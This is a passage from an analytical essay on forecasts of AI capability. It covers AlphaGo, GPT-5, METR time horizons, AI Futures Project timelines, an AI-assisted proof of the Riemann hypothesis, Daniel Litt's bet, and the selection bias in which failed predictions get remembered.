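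Enthusiasts went too far the other way. Within days of AlphaGo's 2016 match, South Korea's government announced an AI investment of about a trillion won, or over $800 million. Yet AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, could not write a sentence or drive a car. Even its descendants had weaknesses at go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman go program with a strategy that no professional would fall for. AlphaGo's method did spread to other tasks. AlphaZero used it for chess and the Japanese game shogi, and the general combination of large networks and trial-and-error learning returned a decade later in models that reason in text. Anyone judging AlphaGo in 2016 needed to consider both what the program could do and what else people could build in the same way, because the method had much wider uses than the program.

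### From a disappointing launch to a famous proof

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared it to an expert with a PhD. The launch presentation included bar charts whose bars did not match their numbers, and users soon shared the "blueberry" mistake. After other users complained about losing the previous model, OpenAI brought it back within days. Marcus and other commentators took the launch as a sign that progress was stalling.

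METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, about 50% longer than that of OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double in six and a half months, close to the long-run average of seven that METR had published in March. This could reasonably be read as evidence that progress wasn't accelerating, but it didn't support the conclusion that progress had stopped.

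The AI Futures Project published its forecasts often enough for us to follow how they changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems start to improve AI by themselves, faster and faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then put his median for this "intelligence explosion" at 2028, with 2027 as the most likely single year. Around the end of 2025, his median was late 2029 for an easier milestone, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. His expectations had therefore slipped by well over a year, though it is hard to tell how much GPT-5's reception contributed.

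Then they moved back:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | AI that could replace a company's software engineers | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that could replace a company's researchers | Kokotajlo gives 50% to its arrival before 2029 |
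| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters think 2027 likely |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change and added that Eli Lifland, another member, had moved his forecast by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly, but that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. The largest jump came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at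 less than 4%.

An event that a model gave a 4% chance is good evidence against that model if a rival model made it likely, and the forecasters began looking for their mistakes. They made the change because of a broad measurement, not one impressive result. That measurement was uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The update of 10 November came ten days before the announcement that surprised almost everyone.

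Most forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take years. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before 20 November, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and that the real consensus was probably somewhat earlier than 2035 because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date.

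Mowshowitz also describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything over 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The crowd's forecast of a 50% chance within nine years implies about a 0.8% chance in a 40-day window, if a proof is equally likely to arrive in any week. Claude's estimate was about one-seventeenth of that, and even the crowd expected the proof too late.

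There were signs before the announcement that AI had apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis. In October, OpenAI's models had proved that every relevant zero of Riemann's function lies within 3/8 of the line on which the hypothesis puts them all. Before that, mathematicians could not rule out zeros at distances arbitrarily close to 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at dinner the evening before the announcement, somebody asked him whether a proof by AI was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and cited the October result.

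Afterwards, some people suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. This has the same structure as blaming an auxiliary assumption, and by the same Bayesian calculation, we should change our beliefs about both the problem's difficulty and AI's capability. Häggström thinks the suggestion is mostly wishful. He quotes Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought, finding much better ways to build AI may be too. Nobody can say yet whether Soares is right, but because he might be, calling the problem easy is not by itself a reason to relax.

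A betting market went further. Before the Riemann proof, it put the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, before 2028 at 5%. Within a week, which also brought other AI results, the price was over 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. Moving from 5% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose a Riemann proof by November 2026 had a 40% chance if P versus NP is resolved before 2028, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The ratio would be 8, which should raise the 5% to about 30%. The jump to 50% may still have been right if 5% was too low, but then traders were correcting an old mistake as well as responding to the news.

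### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025 Litt, the mathematician who had counted the nonsense papers on the Hodge conjecture, posted a joke about overblown predictions for AI. The discussion that followed led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. According to Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), they bet on whether by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* of 2025. The AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge.

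Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. Litt would lose money on average if the chance of such papers was above 25%, so offering the bet implied that he thought the chance was lower. He also said at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in a paper of that quality by 2030 but was unlikely to produce one alone.

In July OpenAI and Google announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Litt called this obviously impressive, but said it obviously did not put an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis "clearly on the horizon" (quoted in Willison 2025). Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, he noted, while good research takes months or years. He said the models might still lack abilities such as long-term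 planning and consistency, but allowed that some of these obstacles might be overcome soon or might have been already.

The proof arrived sixteen months later. Litt's claim was more careful than Piet Hut's hundred-year estimate. Litt denied only that success at one kind of task made success at the other clearly imminent. That is still a sound objection to reading too much into a contest result, even though the Riemann hypothesis has since been proved. By his own account, he misjudged what the models could already do.

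By February 2026, Daniel Litt expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying that he had not been calibrated about existing models, let alone coming ones. He thought this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. His forecasts had moved gradually over the year, so no single case seems to have changed his mind.

He conceded in August, soon after OpenAI published its ten results, although no AI paper had yet met the terms. He told Be Giant that he expected one very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any *Annals* paper, which was "definitely not true". He had also inferred that the models lacked some essential abilities, because a human who had read nearly everything, as they had, would be an excellent mathematician. The models acquired some of those abilities faster than he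 expected and turned out not to need others, because their enormous knowledge made up for them.

Litt had reasoned about the models as he would about a person, much as Dreyfus and Raux's participants did. Few people knew more mathematics or had tested the models more, so expertise in the subject does not remove the habit. He still thinks something is missing from the models. In September, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) discussed what models struggle with, including intuition, building theories and picking the right questions.

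### Limits of a system and limits of its successors

Most of these sceptics made two claims at once, one about the systems of their day and one about what would come later. Separating the claims changes their record considerably:

| Who | About the systems of the time | About what would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Programs could not tell which "pen" was meant: right | No imaginable program could: wrong |
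| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess programs could not play amateur chess: right, for about two years | Counting out moves would not reach the top: wrong for chess |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Machine translation was worse than human translation: right | No predictable prospect of useful translation: wrong within four years for some uses |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Single-layer networks could not compute certain functions: proved | Studying layered networks would be sterile: wrong |
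| Lighthill, 1973 | AI had not done what its promoters promised: right | General-purpose AI was a poor bet: right for decades, then wrong |
| Meyer, 2018 | Grandmasters could find ideas that programs missed: right | More of the best players would beat programs: wrong |
| Litt, 2025 | Models could not do top-level research unaided: right | They probably would not by 2030: he expects to be wrong |

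One reason for the pattern is that claims about existing systems can rest on observation. In 1966, ALPAC could measure how well people understood the machine translations of the time, but it couldn't test a neural translator from 2016. An old program's failures are weak evidence about a new one if the two work in different ways. Bar-Hillel's example fairly represented how 1960 programs would handle an ambiguous word, but it included no observations of later programs.

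A correct claim about current AI systems can quickly become outdated. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged that AI models were "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians. It included Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis among results that illustrated both the abilities and the limits of AI. Three months later, that example had become evidence against the essay's judgment. The judgment may still hold for other parts of a mathematician's work, but anyone repeating it by Christmas would need new evidence.

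In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said that mathematicians are often tempted to comment on what AI can do now without considering where it is heading. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, was asked about the view that AI will not be good at building theories. He replied that people had said the same about doing mathematics at all, and then about research mathematics. Burnham was more cautious, and thought the evidence fitted both a future in which AI hits a ceiling at original ideas and one in which it does not. The earlier failed predictions are a reason to doubt the next claimed limit, but they don't prove that AI will pass every one.

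Enthusiasts misjudged how soon and how widely AI would succeed more than what it could eventually do. Computers now translate books, a computer became better than the world chess champion, and machines descended from the perceptron write and talk. But Simon and Newell's forecast took four times as long to come true as they predicted, and Dostert's was off by at least as much. Buyers of expert systems were right that rules could match specialists on a narrow task, but wrong to suppose that the next task would be as easy. People who read too much into failures made errors just as large. Hut predicted that computers would take five times as long to master go as they did. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like one of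 the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

The two kinds of error also reinforced each other. Lighthill measured AI against its promoters' promises, and ALPAC reported to agencies that expected a return on their money. If Dostert had promised only a rough translator for weather bulletins by 1977, ALPAC might have recommended paying for it. Investors who read too much into XCON's success could see within a few years that they had lost money. But nobody knows what governments lost by reading too much into the failures of the 1960s and 1970s, because the research they gave up was never done, and we can't tell what it would have produced or how much sooner results would have come.

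### The stories that survive

People still talk about these episodes because they ended in dramatic reversals. The episodes are therefore not a random sample of predictions about AI's limits, and they don't show that making such predictions is foolish.

Suppose people make 1,000 claims of the form "no computer will do this within ten years", and 50 of them turn out wrong. If people remember half of the wrong ones, because they make good stories, and one in a hundred of the right ones, the remembered claims will include 25 wrong ones and about ten right ones. Anyone who studied only those would conclude that sceptics were wrong about 70% of the time, when they were wrong 5% of the time.

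In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played the strongest program then available and won 3½–1½. A different program beat him 4–0 in 1989, but Levy had set a time limit and his prediction held within it. Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack is far better known than Levy's bet, although Dreyfus was also right about most of the decade that followed his paper. In 1975 no computer could translate a newspaper well, hold an open conversation or play chess like a master.

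Sceptics who say "never" are also at a disadvantage, because a claim that no computer will ever do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. The reverse is true of enthusiasts' claims that a computer will "eventually" do it. Only predictions with a date, such as Levy's, Litt's, and Simon and Newell's, can be proved either right or wrong.

Forecasts that researchers collect in advance avoid some of these problems because everyone's answers are recorded before the outcome is known. Todd used several such sets to compare 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world affairs, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. Todd also reported his own misses. In 2025 he had forecast that AI would score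 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

The largest standing panel had been more open to surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at around 30%. Knowing only that the event had happened by 2040 would favour the optimists over the pessimists by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1. It happened in the first year after the panel reported, which presumably favours the optimists by more, but the answers to this question do not show how each expert spread the probability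 over the years.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on software, though by less. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three to three and a half hours. Todd notes that AI had passed three hours in April, two months before the institute published those forecasts.

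Yet forecasters did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that in one survey, the median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research and development were mostly accurate. Respondents were mainly younger AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Todd himself points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and that there had been none.

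These records are also biased, because they cover two years in which AI improved unusually fast and mostly include questions that a benchmark could settle. If the forecasts of 1957 had been scored in 1967, Simon and Newell would have ranked last and Dreyfus near the top.
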